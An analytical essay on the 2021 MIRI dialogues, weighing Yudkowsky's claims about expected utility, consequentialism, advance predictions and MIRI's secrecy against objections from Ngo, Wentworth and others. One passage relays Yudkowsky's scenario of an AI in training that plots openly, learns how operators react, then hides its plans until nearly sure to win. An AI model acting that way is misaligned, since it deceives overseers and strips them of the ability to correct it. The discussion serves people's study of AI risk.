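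Ngo asked for predictions that somebody had made with the theory and that had come true. Yudkowsky answered that there weren't many, because people had usually already made the same predictions for shallower reasons. He imagined an evolutionary psychologist who predicts that humans will enjoy activities associated with reproduction. A sceptic thinks of dressing up for dates, which he doesn't enjoy. The psychologist explains that she meant orgasms. The sceptic says everyone knows that, so it's common sense and not a prediction. Yet evolutionary theory does predict it, and the psychologist says no other theory of the mind specifically does.

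Ngo accepted the example of evolution but replied that, although most of what it predicts was already known, biologists have also used it to predict things nobody knew. If expected utility was as powerful as Yudkowsky thought, he argued, it should have yielded such predictions too. Yudkowsky predicted that if developers train a large network until it solves lots of novel problems, it will tend to weight outcomes and possible futures, and will roughly multiply the two weights when it divides limited resources between conflicting plans. Ngo repeated that he was asking for successful predictions. Yudkowsky then predicted that people will want some things more than others and will do what seems likely to get them the things they want most.

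Ngo found it strange that a theory with such strong implications for things nobody could yet check added nothing about things people could check. Yudkowsky replied that it made the same kind of claim about both. For instance, if a regulation stops somebody from making money, the theory predicts that they will look for a way around it. Ngo said that any theory could fit facts like that. Yudkowsky said this was true only of people who derived their predictions incorrectly, and Ngo answered that they were disputing whether Yudkowsky had derived his correctly.

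Yudkowsky never gave Ngo a way to check. He returned to the sceptic, who he thought had no sense of how different the world could have been. He asked why organisms should want things connected with reproduction rather than things connected with rolling down hills. In the same way, he argued, humans wouldn't map out possible futures and choose between them if strong optimisation didn't produce minds that do this.

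Ngo worried that when an elegant theory fits the known facts, people easily overestimate how strongly those facts support it. He thought falsifiable predictions were more or less the only reliable protection against this. He said that people had also misapplied evolutionary psychology, and that it was hard to tell who had done so without asking them for advance predictions. He could have understood Yudkowsky calling the lack of predictions an unfortunate weakness, but he was surprised that Yudkowsky didn't seem to mind it.

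Yudkowsky said he would love to have a theory with a record of detailed predictions, but there were only two major data points on general intelligence, natural selection and humans. In his view, one could either reason carefully about those two, even though their outcomes were already known, or profess modesty and rely on unstated theories instead. Ngo thought that having so few cases made it worse that nobody had used the theory to predict anything about them.

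Yudkowsky also asked what Ngo expected to see if the theory was true, and what so simple an idea could predict that no other theory could. Ngo answered only that deep theories tend to shed light in unexpected places, and that he wasn't sure whether expected utility was deep. Yudkowsky asked whether addition and probability were deep theories. Ngo said they were, and that both had led to novel predictions. For probability, he gave the example of the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent random quantities roughly follows a bell curve. Yudkowsky replied that he could then count every optimisation algorithm that uses expected utility as a success for the theory, though he thought this would be too easy and would have little to do with what happens inside an AGI. Ngo called such examples better than nothing but still fairly unsatisfying.

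Yudkowsky said that the missing predictions lowered his confidence. If this were thermodynamics, he would tell people that they couldn't build a perpetual motion machine, and there would be no debate. Here he said that it sure looked like X, but that people should watch for a miracle. He argued that someone lost in a forest tries to work out which way is north rather than announcing that he lacks an experimentally tested theory of forests, though he shouldn't then walk as confidently as he would with a map. Ngo said he wasn't asking anyone to feel helpless. In his view, he had pointed to a large warning sign, and Yudkowsky seemed to be speeding past it while denying that such signs exist.

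The second half of that complaint is unfair, because the forest traveller does allow for his lack of a map. But the size of that allowance matters a lot, and Yudkowsky never put a number on it. Someone who gives humanity less than a 10% chance of being saved by a miracle hasn't obviously reduced his confidence very much. Soares, who was moderating, felt the discussion was going in a circle. He suggested that Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about which conclusions people may draw from which observations, and that this might explain why Yudkowsky's probabilities were concentrated and Ngo's weren't.

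### The disagreement in numbers

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes it easier to see where they differed:

P(theory | fact) = P(theory) × P(fact | theory) ÷ [P(theory) × P(fact | theory) + P(rivals) × P(fact | rivals)]

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a listener gives Yudkowsky's theory a 20% chance of being true and its rivals the other 80%. The theory guarantees some fact, for example that humans plan by imagining possible futures. If the rivals gave that fact a probability of only 0.1, the theory's chance rises to about 71%:

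0.2 × 1 ÷ (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.2 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 0.71

If the rivals gave it a probability of 0.9, the theory gains almost nothing:

0.2 × 1 ÷ (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.2 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 0.22

Yudkowsky's sceptic is using a figure of something like 0.9, because he has always known about orgasms and can't picture animals without a drive to reproduce. Yudkowsky thinks the right figure is much lower. The formula supports him on one point, because it doesn't depend on when anyone learned the fact. It depends on how probable the fact was under the rival theories, and "everybody knows that" doesn't establish that probability.

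But the listener has to choose between 0.1 and 0.9 after seeing the fact, with nothing to check the choice against, and will find 0.1 natural if they like the theory and 0.9 if they don't. An advance prediction helps because both sides have to choose their numbers before they know which numbers will favor their view.

The calculations above also assume that the theory guaranteed the fact, which may be wrong. A theory that could have explained any of ten outcomes equally well gave each of them a probability of only 0.1. If its rivals also gave the fact 0.1, the listener's confidence in the theory should stay at 20%. Ngo gave an example of such a theory in the comments on the log. Somebody had said that a theory of AGI as the next stage of capitalism would be easy to refute, since a misaligned AI that killed everyone would end capitalism. Ngo answered that a believer could call this capitalism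 becoming ever more destructive, or could quote Marx on capitalism containing the seeds of its own destruction.

Yudkowsky's handling of the agent who passes up money out of honour raises the same doubt about consequentialism.

### Calculus, gravity and George Soros

Yudkowsky and Ngo continued the argument in the public comments, and Bensinger later reprinted the main exchange at the start of *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, the final log in the series. Yudkowsky thought Ngo was treating two different kinds of idea as one. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world, and it led to the bold prediction of a new planet, Neptune, whereas probability theory is mathematics and is valid whatever the world is like. Yudkowsky suggested that Ngo felt probability theory ought to have a similar prediction, and had searched until he found the central limit theorem.

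Yudkowsky argued that the right question about a mathematical tool is how we know that a particular thing in the world is close to the abstraction. Someone could sensibly ask Newton how he knew that his calculus described the planets, but it would be confused to ask him to prove that calculus was worthy of the planets by using it to make some valuable object, as if it were alchemy. Yudkowsky added that explaining how far to trust ideas of this kind would take a series of posts that he didn't have time to write.

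One commenter urged Yudkowsky to write this second missing explanation, because it might clear up much of the confusion about his position. Ngo advised against it, saying that Yudkowsky had already written at great length about how to think, and that agreeing on high-level principles first has a very poor record of improving anyone's work. He wanted Yudkowsky to keep correcting particular mistakes until other people had enough examples to generalise from.

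Yudkowsky's distinction is sound, but if expected utility is a tool like calculus, its mathematical validity can't show that an AGI will resemble the abstraction. That claim needs separate evidence, and Yudkowsky's evidence for it was the same two data points.

Ngo replied that he first had to ask whether the abstraction even made sense. Yudkowsky had the abstraction of consequentialism in his head and Ngo didn't, so when Yudkowsky told him that the theory predicted X, Ngo felt much as he would if the investor George Soros told him that something was a prediction of Soros's theory of reflexivity, roughly the idea that investors' beliefs about a market change the market itself. He wouldn't know what to do with that information. He thought the problem with reflexivity was mainly that, outside a few special cases, it was too poorly defined to yield robust predictions, rather than that it fitted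 markets badly. He said the same of complexity theorists who talk about self-organisation.

The most reliable remedy would have been for Yudkowsky to explain the whole abstraction. Since that was so difficult, Ngo's "backup plan" was to ask for impressive advance predictions, which he didn't think Soros could produce. Ngo wanted to distinguish crisp abstractions from evocative metaphors, and he asked for predictions for the same reason that people ask each other to bet. He wasn't asking Yudkowsky to be humble or to follow the rules of science for their own sake.

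Ngo also gave the example of using fluid dynamics as a metaphor for the economy, since money flows and markets can be turbulent. It would be hard, he said, to explain exactly what was wrong with the result. He admitted that the comparison was exaggerated, because he did think consequentialism was an important idea. But he said expected utility was well defined only in very limited artificial settings, and he suspected that beyond them people were relying on vague intuitions about how the formalism carries over. In mechanics, by contrast, everyone can see exactly how calculus applies. He put evolution somewhere in between, because people who extend it to culture can easily confuse themselves.

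This argument is much better than the one Ngo made in September, when he said that deep theories make many surprising predictions. Yudkowsky could answer that one by pointing to addition, which doesn't need surprising predictions to support it because anyone can learn all of it and check. A listener needs predictions when the speaker hasn't conveyed part of the idea, whether by choice or not. Bensinger's reprint of the exchange ends with Ngo's comment.

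John Wentworth, who was much more sympathetic to Yudkowsky's way of thinking, gave Ngo some support. He said he regarded coherence and consequentialism as separate, and wasn't sure whether Yudkowsky would agree. He knew of no good mathematical formulation of what Yudkowsky seemed to mean by consequentialism, which made it hard to check whether two people using the word meant the same thing.

### Wentworth's prediction about bacteria

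Wentworth also made some predictions, as Ngo had asked. A bacterium needs energy, amino acids, fats for its membrane and so on. It can often turn substance A into substance B and B back into A, because its surroundings sometimes contain plenty of A and sometimes plenty of B. If converting back and forth wastes energy, Wentworth expected the bacterium to shut down one of the two pathways, depending on which substance was more abundant.

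That much is fairly obvious, but he generalised it to any number of reactions. He predicted that, at any given time, a biologist will be able to give each substance in the cell a value such that the cell suppresses every reaction whose ingredients have a higher total value than its products, or at least doesn't promote it.

A small example shows what this rules out. Suppose that turning A into B uses up one unit of ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell, and that turning B back into A uses nothing. If the cell runs both reactions at once, the values v have to satisfy

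v(A) + v(ATP) ≤ v(B) and v(B) ≤ v(A)

Together these give v(ATP) ≤ 0, so energy would have to be worth nothing or less to the cell. If energy is worth something, no set of values fits, just as none fits the agent who keeps trading apples for oranges and back at a loss. The prediction becomes interesting when the loop runs through dozens of reactions and nobody can see the waste.

This version doesn't involve probability, so Wentworth sketched another for organisms that store resources, for example as fat. The value of a stored resource today should be a weighted average of its values in the environments the organism might soon face, and the weights should be consistent across resources. He said this part was less worked out. He hadn't seen any data on whether either prediction held, so he offered both as advance predictions. Ngo said that collecting more examples like this was one of the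 most promising ways to narrow the gap between Yudkowsky's understanding of consequentialism and other people's.

Wentworth wrote that if the prediction turned out false, biologists would probably have discovered something interesting, such as a cell using resources for a useful job that nobody had understood yet. Another commenter objected that this sounded as though nothing the bacteria did could refute the theory, and he asked which part, if false, would refute the rest. He compared the situation with the P versus NP problem in computer science, where researchers can quickly reject many attempted proofs because they have proved that certain methods can't settle the question. He said Yudkowsky and Wentworth seemed able to reject ideas for safe AI just as quickly, but hadn't written down their reasons in a form that others could test.

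Wentworth answered that the fallback was also falsifiable. If biologists looked into an anomaly and found nothing new, that would be "a very big strike against expected utility theory". The commenter Vaniver made a similar point about thermodynamics. If an engine seemed to beat the theoretical limit on efficiency, Vaniver would first look for a hidden energy source, but enough such engines would be convincing. The objector liked Wentworth's answer and agreed that such failures aren't worrying at first.

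Wentworth's answer meets the objection provided that there is a limit on the search for hidden benefits, because a determined biologist can nearly always suggest some use for a wasteful reaction. Wentworth set part of that limit by saying he expected few exceptions in metabolism and many in signalling networks, where cells burn energy to hold a concentration steady or to respond quickly. He didn't say how long biologists should search before counting an anomaly against the theory.

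Even a clear success would only partly support Yudkowsky's position. It would show that natural selection removes self-defeating loops from a cell's chemistry, which is some evidence that other kinds of optimisation remove such loops too. But it wouldn't show that training produces a system that plans, and Wentworth himself says that coherence can occur without consequentialism.

Another commenter proposed a different candidate from reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error to collect reward. Much of the field rests on the Bellman equation. In the commenter's simplified version, the value of a situation must equal its immediate reward plus the best expected value among the situations the agent can choose to enter next. A program can start with random values, adjust them until they satisfy the equation, and end up behaving optimally. DeepMind used this approach to play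 Atari games. Ngo found the example very helpful but said he would have to think much more about how far it supported Yudkowsky's uses of the theory. It probably supports them less than the bacteria would, because programmers built expected utility into these systems, and Yudkowsky claims it will appear in systems where nobody put it in.

### Where expected utility might fail

A commenter called dxu couldn't tell how Ngo thought expected utility theory would fail, even supposing that Yudkowsky was wrong about it. Without such an account, dxu gave little weight to the question of why the theory had made so few successful predictions. In dxu's view, some theories are so closely tied to other things we know that someone who understands them can no longer coherently imagine them being false. The conservation of energy, for example, follows from a symmetry in the laws of physics. Therefore, dxu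 thought, a critic of such a theory has to find a specific flaw in the argument for it, or a specific way in which AGI differs from the cases it describes. He suspected Ngo of looking for a shortcut.

Ngo agreed that he couldn't say where the theory would break down. He argued that most attempts to unify distant subjects never become definite enough to be wrong, so asking him how expected utility was wrong about AI was like asking how fluid dynamics was wrong about the economy. He also thought dxu had put the burden of proof in the wrong place, because anyone who accepted a deep theory of AGI on those terms would also have to accept rival deep theories that link AGI to capitalism, symbolic logic or ethics. When another commenter said that people with a record like Yudkowsky's should trust their strong intuitions, Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky should, but he was asking what outsiders should believe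 if they didn't have time to absorb and evaluate those intuitions.

This defence is reasonable for an outsider who only wants to withhold belief. Ngo went further, because he was more hopeful about humanity's prospects than Yudkowsky was. To support that view, he needed some account of how trained systems would depart from the consequentialist pattern, and he could have used it to make advance predictions himself. He also never said what prediction would have satisfied him, though his response to Wentworth gave a fair idea.

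Ngo asked about Yudkowsky's track record more directly when the two talked on 4 October. He asked whether Yudkowsky had made any advance predictions between about 2008 and 2015 of what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky answered "not especially that come to mind", and said that on his model he wasn't supposed to know such things, except in rare flashes of predictability. That is consistent, since a theory of where AI ends up needn't predict what happens along the way, but it left Ngo with nothing he could check before AI reached that point.

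In the same conversation, Yudkowsky called GPT-3 some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, who had helped lead the work on it at OpenAI, because Amodei seemed to have made "something like an advance prediction about it". Ngo then looked for a future result on which he and Yudkowsky would disagree. He asked about an AI that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor, and Yudkowsky said it could do this by repeating points from the internet without being able to do science. Ngo noted that Yudkowsky's view didn't even rule out narrow AIs writing scientific papers that got good reviews, because Yudkowsky didn't trust the reviewers. Ngo thought this position was reasonable but said it made it harder to find tests on which they had opposing predictions.

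## Reasons kept private and the argument from what more knowledge would show

Yudkowsky also had reasons that he thought he could state but didn't want to. He said so most plainly on 25 September 2021, while arguing with Ngo in the margins of Ngo's written case. Ngo had explained in detail why humans can do so much more than chimpanzees, and had described Yudkowsky's view as an extrapolation without such details. Yudkowsky replied that he never sounded confident unless he thought his own picture was more detailed than the other person's. To prove it, he would have had to list correctly everything that developers must add to systems like GPT-3 to get AGI, and he thought winning the debate that way would do the world no good. He also didn't want to win with a list that was convincing but wrong.

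Ngo apologised for his inference and asked how they could make progress without spreading dangerous information. He began with much the same question when they talked again on 4 October, in a conversation that MIRI published in February 2022. Yudkowsky described the problem as a dilemma. If a theory about AGI's capabilities is true, "it is a disservice to Earth to speak it", and if it is false, an argument based on it is unsound.

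The dilemma explains why Yudkowsky kept quiet, but someone with a bad theory would feel the same duty to say nothing. It also leaves out some options, since Yudkowsky could have told a few people he trusted or stated only as much of the theory as a sceptic would need.

Later in the same conversation, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky would publicly discuss the mental steps that inventing nanotechnology would take. In a partial answer, Yudkowsky mentioned throwing away the generalisations behind one's earlier answers, finding new ways to represent a question, and working out which questions to ask. He hoped this would be useless to AI developers. It probably is, but it is so general that it is also of little use to a sceptic.

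### What else Yudkowsky held back

From the start, Yudkowsky was reluctant to speculate in print about clever ways to build an AGI. He said so on 5 September, when he and Ngo were discussing how an AGI might become more dangerous as its owners gave it more computing power. He thought anyone really clever would keep quiet about what GPT-3's approach was missing.

Yudkowsky was also cautious about private audiences. In the log of follow-up comments by Bensinger, Tallinn and Yudkowsky, Tallinn imagined Amodei replying that GPT-3 lacked nothing fundamental and was merely underpowered. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't yet trust Anthropic, the company Amodei had recently co-founded, or DeepMind enough to argue specifics with them.

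He kept his preferred pivotal act private for a different reason, which was that people would find it politically unacceptable. Melting all GPUs was equally unacceptable, but he could use it as a stand-in because he had no plan to do it. His silence is understandable, but listeners can't check whether the act he had in mind needs a dangerously capable AI.

Yudkowsky also didn't say how far below 10% he put the chance of a miracle. Such a chance is hard to estimate, but a 9% chance would justify quite different plans from a 0.1% chance.

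The explanation Yudkowsky was writing with Cotra might have helped the most. When Ngo heard about it on 5 September, he gave less priority to getting an explanation in the chat, because he expected one to appear anyway. At the end of the session he asked when it would come out. Yudkowsky gave no date, and said he wouldn't point Ngo to the draft even if Cotra agreed, because readers of the log then couldn't follow the discussion. The write-up isn't in the published conversations and doesn't seem to have come out elsewhere.

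Ngo was also holding back, and said on 8 September that he had avoided geopolitics partly because making public claims about it felt sensitive. Soares offered to strike sensitive passages from the record, but Yudkowsky was reluctant to have discussions they planned to delete, because the rest of the debate would make less sense without them. He suggested that they avoid addressing such things directly if they could.

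Yudkowsky did reveal one thing he had kept to himself when Tallinn asked him in September what it would look like if an AI in training began to turn against its makers. He described an AI that at first plots openly, then learns how its operators react to what they see, and then hides its plans until it is almost certain to win. He said he could have written most of this by 2010. He had been treating it as a test of whether anyone else in AI safety would come up with it unprompted, and had concluded that nobody would.

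Tallinn could now go through the argument and find the step that gave him trouble, which nobody could do with Yudkowsky's private theory of AGI. He could picture a simple program that plans ahead and takes its operators' reactions into account, but he couldn't see how to program even a toy example of an AI that hides its thoughts from people who can read them. Yudkowsky agreed that this was much harder to specify. But he said the scenario contained no great insight into AI, so its quality is weak evidence about the theory he was still keeping private.

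### MIRI's policy of not publishing by default

Secrecy was already normal at MIRI before the 2021 dialogues. In *2018 update our new research directions*, Nate Soares (2018) announced that most of the institute's results would stay internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) describes this as the policy for its research overall.

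Soares worried that ideas for making AI safe might also help people build it. He compared two kinds of mathematics. Interval arithmetic gives guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the result of a calculation, which makes the calculation more trustworthy but no faster. If MIRI's ideas were like that, he thought MIRI should publish them as widely as possible. But probability theory helped people invent modern machine learning, even though nobody could have classified pictures with it alone. Soares didn't think anyone could tell in advance which of the two MIRI's ideas would resemble.

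Another reason for the policy was that some staff, including Soares, had noticed themselves shying away from ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet considered, and they reported thinking more freely in closed rooms. Soares added that MIRI's ideas were still too confused to be much use to outsiders. He compared them to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who had sound intuitions about electromagnetism but needed hundreds of pages of notes to convey them. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed them in a few equations. Soares thought most scientists could skip the notebooks and wait for the equations.

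The Faraday comparison shows that a person can be right for years before anyone can state his ideas properly, but Faraday's contemporaries could repeat his experiments. Soares admitted that secrecy would deprive MIRI of outside feedback and make it harder for donors to judge whether the work deserved support. Anyone trying to judge Yudkowsky's intuitions in 2021 had the same difficulty. In a footnote, Soares wrote that he and other senior staff had never been particularly good at explaining what they were doing and why, and that they had now stopped making it a priority to try.

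### Guessing which way the details would push

Yudkowsky argued that even people who didn't know how intelligence works could see that learning any of the specifics would make them more pessimistic. He concluded that they should become more pessimistic right away.

An early form of the argument appears about forty minutes into the session of 5 September. Ngo had suggested that an AI could become extremely good at proving theorems without having any goals in the real world. Yudkowsky answered that Ngo's estimates were predictably biased, because Ngo didn't know what machinery theorem-proving needs and so imagined it as more separate from other abilities than it is. Half an hour later, Yudkowsky argued that as long as Ngo didn't know what science and taking over the world had in common, he would likewise overestimate how good an AI could get at science without also becoming able to take over.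 Yudkowsky had turned to this argument because his direct explanations kept failing.

On 4 October Yudkowsky illustrated this argument with a watch. A watch has one battery and one timing mechanism, and a few gears make the minute hand and the second hand move at different speeds. Someone who sees only the face might think the speeds differ for unrelated reasons. Yudkowsky expected any good model of intelligence to show that the abilities involved are connected, as the hands are.

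Just before this, Yudkowsky had suggested that Ngo imagine a detailed model of intelligence, even a wrong one, and see which way it would shift his beliefs. Ngo thought of two. In one, a scientist has to pursue goals at every stage, from choosing hypotheses to testing them. In the other, discoveries depend on flashes of insight, which come from a system that matches patterns with little connection to the effects on the world. The pattern-matching scientist sounds much safer. Yudkowsky told Ngo that the goal-pursuing model was true and the other false, and offered the watch as a way to tell.

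He also gave a better reason, that flashes of insight come to people whose past successes and failures have trained them to look in the right places. Still, the exercise hadn't gone as he claimed it would. Ngo had imagined two models, which changed his view in opposite directions until Yudkowsky told him which one to discard.

Yudkowsky used the same argument against estimating from biology how much computing power AGI will need, as a recent Open Philanthropy publication had done. By his account, the estimate was based on a hypothetical network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), trained for 10¹³ steps of 10¹⁶ operations each, or 10²⁹ operations in all. The size of the network came from a comparison with the human brain, and the number of steps from trends in existing systems.

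Yudkowsky thought that anyone who knew how the first AGI would use computation would drop the comparison between brains and AGI. People know in detail how bodies and computers use energy, so they can see that one figure can't be used to estimate the other. He thought the comparison between brains and AGI looks plausible only because nobody knows the details of either, so people are matching "an unknown key to an unknown lock".

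This is a good warning about analogies between things nobody understands, but it doesn't show whether AGI will need more or fewer than 10²⁹ operations. A listener who gives up the analogy should therefore become less certain, but not necessarily more pessimistic. Yudkowsky's own doubts about the estimate came from specific ideas, which he wouldn't share, about how to build AGI without simply enlarging current systems.

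As general evidence, he said he had often learned specifics about one subject, changed his mind about another, and then realised that any specifics would have moved him in the same direction. But he noticed this afterwards, when the direction is bound to look more obvious. The argument almost never changed people's minds when he tried it, so he also worried that people need experience of making real discoveries before it can persuade them. He had designed it to get around the things he couldn't or wouldn't explain, but it was also hard to convey.

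### The averaging rule

Yudkowsky didn't spell out the rule behind his argument, but it follows from ordinary probability theory. Your present belief should equal the average of the beliefs you expect to hold after learning more, each weighted by how likely you think it is. For a range of possible models of how intelligence works, that means

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(model) × P(catastrophe | model)

If you are sure that tomorrow's reading will leave you more worried, whatever it turns out to contain, you should be more worried today.

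Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener puts the risk of catastrophe at 30%. Yudkowsky then tells him that every detailed model of intelligence would put it at 70%. The listener thinks there is an even chance that this is true, and that otherwise the details would leave him at 30% on average. He should now say 50%:

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%

He has moved twenty points without learning any details. The rule is sound, but the result depends on the 0.5, which is his trust in Yudkowsky's report. If he gave the report a one-in-ten chance of being right, he should say 34%, and if nine in ten, 66%. The rule doesn't determine how much he should trust the report. He might already have taken Yudkowsky's confidence into account when he settled on 30%, and if so, he shouldn't count it again.

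The watch example was meant to reduce the need for trust. If connected things generally look separate when the machinery linking them is hidden, a listener can check this on familiar examples and then apply it to intelligence without relying on anyone's private theory. This works only if people mistake connected things for separate ones much more often than they make the opposite mistake.

### Ngo's replies

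Ngo pointed out on 5 September that there is also a bias in the opposite direction. When people don't know how different human abilities work, they tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed at once. He said, for example, that someone who knew nothing about eyes, ears, or the parts of the brain that serve them would be too quick to assume that any thinking being must both see and hear.

This matters a great deal for the calculation. The listener assumed that if Yudkowsky was wrong, the details would leave him at 30%. But they might show him that the dangerous abilities are more separate than he had thought, and bring him down to 10%. If he then gives Yudkowsky's report a one-in-three chance of being right, he should say

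⅓ × 70% + ⅔ × 10% = 30%

which is where he started.

Yudkowsky himself relied on this opposite bias three days later, when he and Ngo were discussing why AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, couldn't go on to design nanomachines. Yudkowsky said that both tasks might just sound like thinking to an outsider, but that any specific model of why nobody had yet built an AI nanoengineer would show that they need different kinds of thinking. Here ignorance makes two abilities look more alike than they are. He may well be right about both proteins and theorem-proving, but if so, a listener has to know something about each case to tell whether more detail would make the abilities look more alike or less.

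On 4 October Ngo added an example from his own experience. He had once found fairly compelling the argument that AI would suddenly take off because humans, by biological standards, had done so, but he found it less compelling after looking into how humans came to differ from chimpanzees. In his written case, he doubted there had been a major change in how the brain works, because human and chimpanzee brains are so similar and evolved apart for so short a time. He thought humans had pulled ahead because of bigger brains, a rich culture, and small adaptations for learning from it, such as infants' attention to language. AI systems learn from human culture from the beginning, so he didn't expect them to get a sudden boost from it later.

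Yudkowsky replied that AI would have advantages humans lacked, since brains can't be joined together but people could probably keep running more of an AI. Ngo said details had weakened this argument for him too, because it was hard to improve a trained network by giving it more computing power while it ran. Yudkowsky answered that this was why somebody would invent a better design. He was right about that. Since 2024, developers have released models that give better answers when they use more computation for reasoning, so one of the details that had moved Ngo away from Yudkowsky's view was only temporarily true.

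Soares then said he understood Ngo to be asking Yudkowsky to either withdraw or clarify the claim that specifics would move Ngo in a predictable direction. Yudkowsky said he didn't know how to make the argument for exactly what Ngo cared about, partly because he didn't understand Ngo's model, and that he had only been suggesting one way past the dilemma. This was a large retreat from his claim that any truth about intelligence would push people towards his view.

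He then gave a more modest version that holds up better. Complicated systems often have thresholds as well as smooth stretches, he said, and people expect the history of AI to be smooth only because they don't know it yet. If culture was a threshold for humans, he argued, Ngo should expect AI to have some odd thresholds of its own rather than none.

Shulman suggested in a comment on Ngo's written case that making an AI slightly more reliable at each step of its reasoning could have a disproportionate effect on programming, engineering and strategy. For example, if a single mistake ruins a hundred-step task, an AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed about 90% of the time.

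Ngo replied that people would fill in for whatever AI couldn't yet do, which would smooth out its effects. He thought early humans would also have developed more gradually if they had been able to learn culture from another intelligent species. Yudkowsky said that something like this was part of why he expected AI to have little effect on the economy until it could bypass humans altogether. A listener can accept Yudkowsky's point about thresholds without trusting any private theory, but it is only a reason to expect surprises, without showing when they will come or how dangerous they will be.

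### What the details did to people's views

Ngo and Yudkowsky both changed their minds a little when they looked at specifics. Ngo found Yudkowsky's position more compelling after they discussed what inventing nanotechnology would involve, though he wasn't sure how much of this came from a vague feeling that intelligence is magic. By the end of his written case, he also thought AI was riskier than he had previously believed, and that the government measures he had hoped for needed more effort than he could reasonably expect. But he found the arguments about consequentialism less convincing than he had expected.

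Yudkowsky became slightly more hopeful about one of those measures. He had thought that controlling the world's AI chips would take a level of cooperation like that of the Second World War. Shulman told him that the supply of advanced chips depends on very few firms, and that only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Yudkowsky then allowed that the level of the First World War might be enough, at least for a while. Shulman's point was about industry, not how intelligence works, so it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's argument, but it is a case where learning more made him less pessimistic.

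On 4 October Ngo also tried using an argument of the same form as Yudkowsky's to support optimism. He expected that people would discover many details about AI that would help them control it, much as knowing how uranium enrichment works makes it easier to plan arms control. Yudkowsky objected that complicated things aren't generally easier for governments to control. The objection is fair, but Ngo could object in a similar way to the claim that unknown details will generally turn out badly.

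Yudkowsky's most useful version of the argument needs no private information. On 6 November, Shah and Yudkowsky began the last conversation of the series with Yudkowsky's claim that optimistic plans for AGI survive only because people describe them abstractly. Someone might propose an AGI that "just helps humans". When asked how powerful it is, they imagine it handing people complete instructions for building nanomachines, but when asked how safe it is, they imagine it giving a mathematician a hint about a theorem. If they had to write down one thing that the AGI does, they would see that giving the hint isn't powerful and that handing over the instructions isn't safe, since nobody could check them all.

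Anyone can try this on their own favourite plan, so it requires much less trust than a report about what unseen models would show. But the details people fill in may be wrong. In notes in the log by Bensinger and colleagues, Soares imagined Ngo objecting that such concrete scenarios assume today's politics, when the world may have changed a great deal by the time AGI arrives. He imagined Yudkowsky answering that the changes people suggested all seemed to be improvements.

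## Attempts by Soares, Ngo and Shah to restate the argument

Soares, Ngo and Shah each tried to restate Yudkowsky's argument in the autumn of 2021. Soares already agreed with it, Ngo doubted it, and Shah accepted much of it but not the conclusion. In a paraphrase test, you restate someone's view until they accept the restatement. The speakers also call this an ideological Turing test (ITT), after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. It is one way to find out whether other people can learn Yudkowsky's side well enough to speak for it. If they can, at least part of what he found hard to convey can be passed on. Soares had presumably done so, since he could write both sides of an imaginary argument between Ngo and Yudkowsky.

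### Yudkowsky's corrections to Ngo

Ngo wrote a summary after each of the sessions on 5 and 8 September. The first log of Ngo and Yudkowsky's discussions preserves Ngo's wording, Yudkowsky's comments and Ngo's changes.

| Ngo's first wording | Ngo's revised wording |
|---|---|
| Alignment techniques "will not be good enough" | "On our current trajectory", they will be very far from adequate |
| "The core concept" that people have trouble grasping | "A core concept" |
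| The AI's search for solutions "is so general" | It "is by default so general" |
| "It'll be very hard to" confine the search | "I don't currently see how to" confine it |

Most of these changes weaken a claim without changing the reasons for it. They follow from Yudkowsky's point that he wasn't making an unconditional prediction. Ngo had also written that, on Yudkowsky's view, no training regime leads an AI to spend 99% of its time on a problem and only 1% on manipulating people. Yudkowsky limited this to the regimes people would come up with first, in the few months or years before somebody else destroyed the world. He kept insisting on such limits because he thought hope might come from a simple method he had failed to think of.

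Ngo later told Shah that he kept saying "oh so you think X is impossible", and that Yudkowsky kept replying that X was possible but really hard. Yudkowsky added that X was hard to do correctly on the first try when failure kills you. Soares thought both men had a point. He said "you can't" is a reasonable summary if nobody gets a safety property by default and there isn't time to work out how to get it. But he said the distinction between "impossible" and "really hard" matters to someone who accepts the rest of the argument, because it separates describing the situation from giving up.

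One correction concerned the content of Ngo's restatement, which described a deep connection between solving intellectual problems and taking over the world. Yudkowsky replied that intellectual problems weren't special, and that chipping handaxes had the same connection if you learned to do it in a very general way. Otherwise Ngo got the reasons roughly right but misstated the strength of the claims, which suggests he hadn't missed the idea altogether.

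Yudkowsky was more annoyed about emphasis. The summary called one of his thought experiments "particularly helpful", and he suggested changing this to "attempted explanatory", since he didn't think most readers had understood it. He was puzzled that Ngo so often treated whatever Yudkowsky had said a sentence about as "the Key Thing". He saw this as part of a wider failure by people in effective altruism, the charitable movement many AI safety researchers belong to, to pass the test on MIRI's views. He offered two explanations, which he admitted were uncharitable. Treating an idea as MIRI's obsession makes MIRI look weird, and it lets the critic avoid thinking that he himself is stuck on a minor point. Yudkowsky added that believing other people are stuck on minor points can be flattering too.

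Ngo said he had stressed the thought experiment because it resembled the time-travel story that Yudkowsky had called a key moment in his own understanding, and consequentialism because it kept coming up. He asked what role consequentialism played if it wasn't central. Yudkowsky answered, in effect, that it was where people got stuck. On 8 September he had said that he would have been explaining different things if Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher at Facebook, had been running effective altruism. According to Soares's notes, Yudkowsky saw the points about consequentialism as obvious background facts.

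On 6 November Yudkowsky turned this complaint into rules for summarising the dialogue. People should write "Eliezer replied that" instead of "Eliezer's main reply is", and "Eliezer's point in response was" instead of "Eliezer thinks the key point is". The phrases he rejected guess at what is in his mind instead of reporting what the summariser saw. He wrote that he had spent earlier years arguing that superintelligence was possible at all, and that nobody should have concluded that this was his central idea either.

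The rules are sensible, but they leave out how much a forecast depends on each idea, which a critic needs to know. A person's whole forecast can depend on an idea he finds obvious and hardly thinks about. Someone who finds a flaw in the argument about consequentialism can't tell from "Eliezer replied that" whether the flaw should make Yudkowsky less worried.

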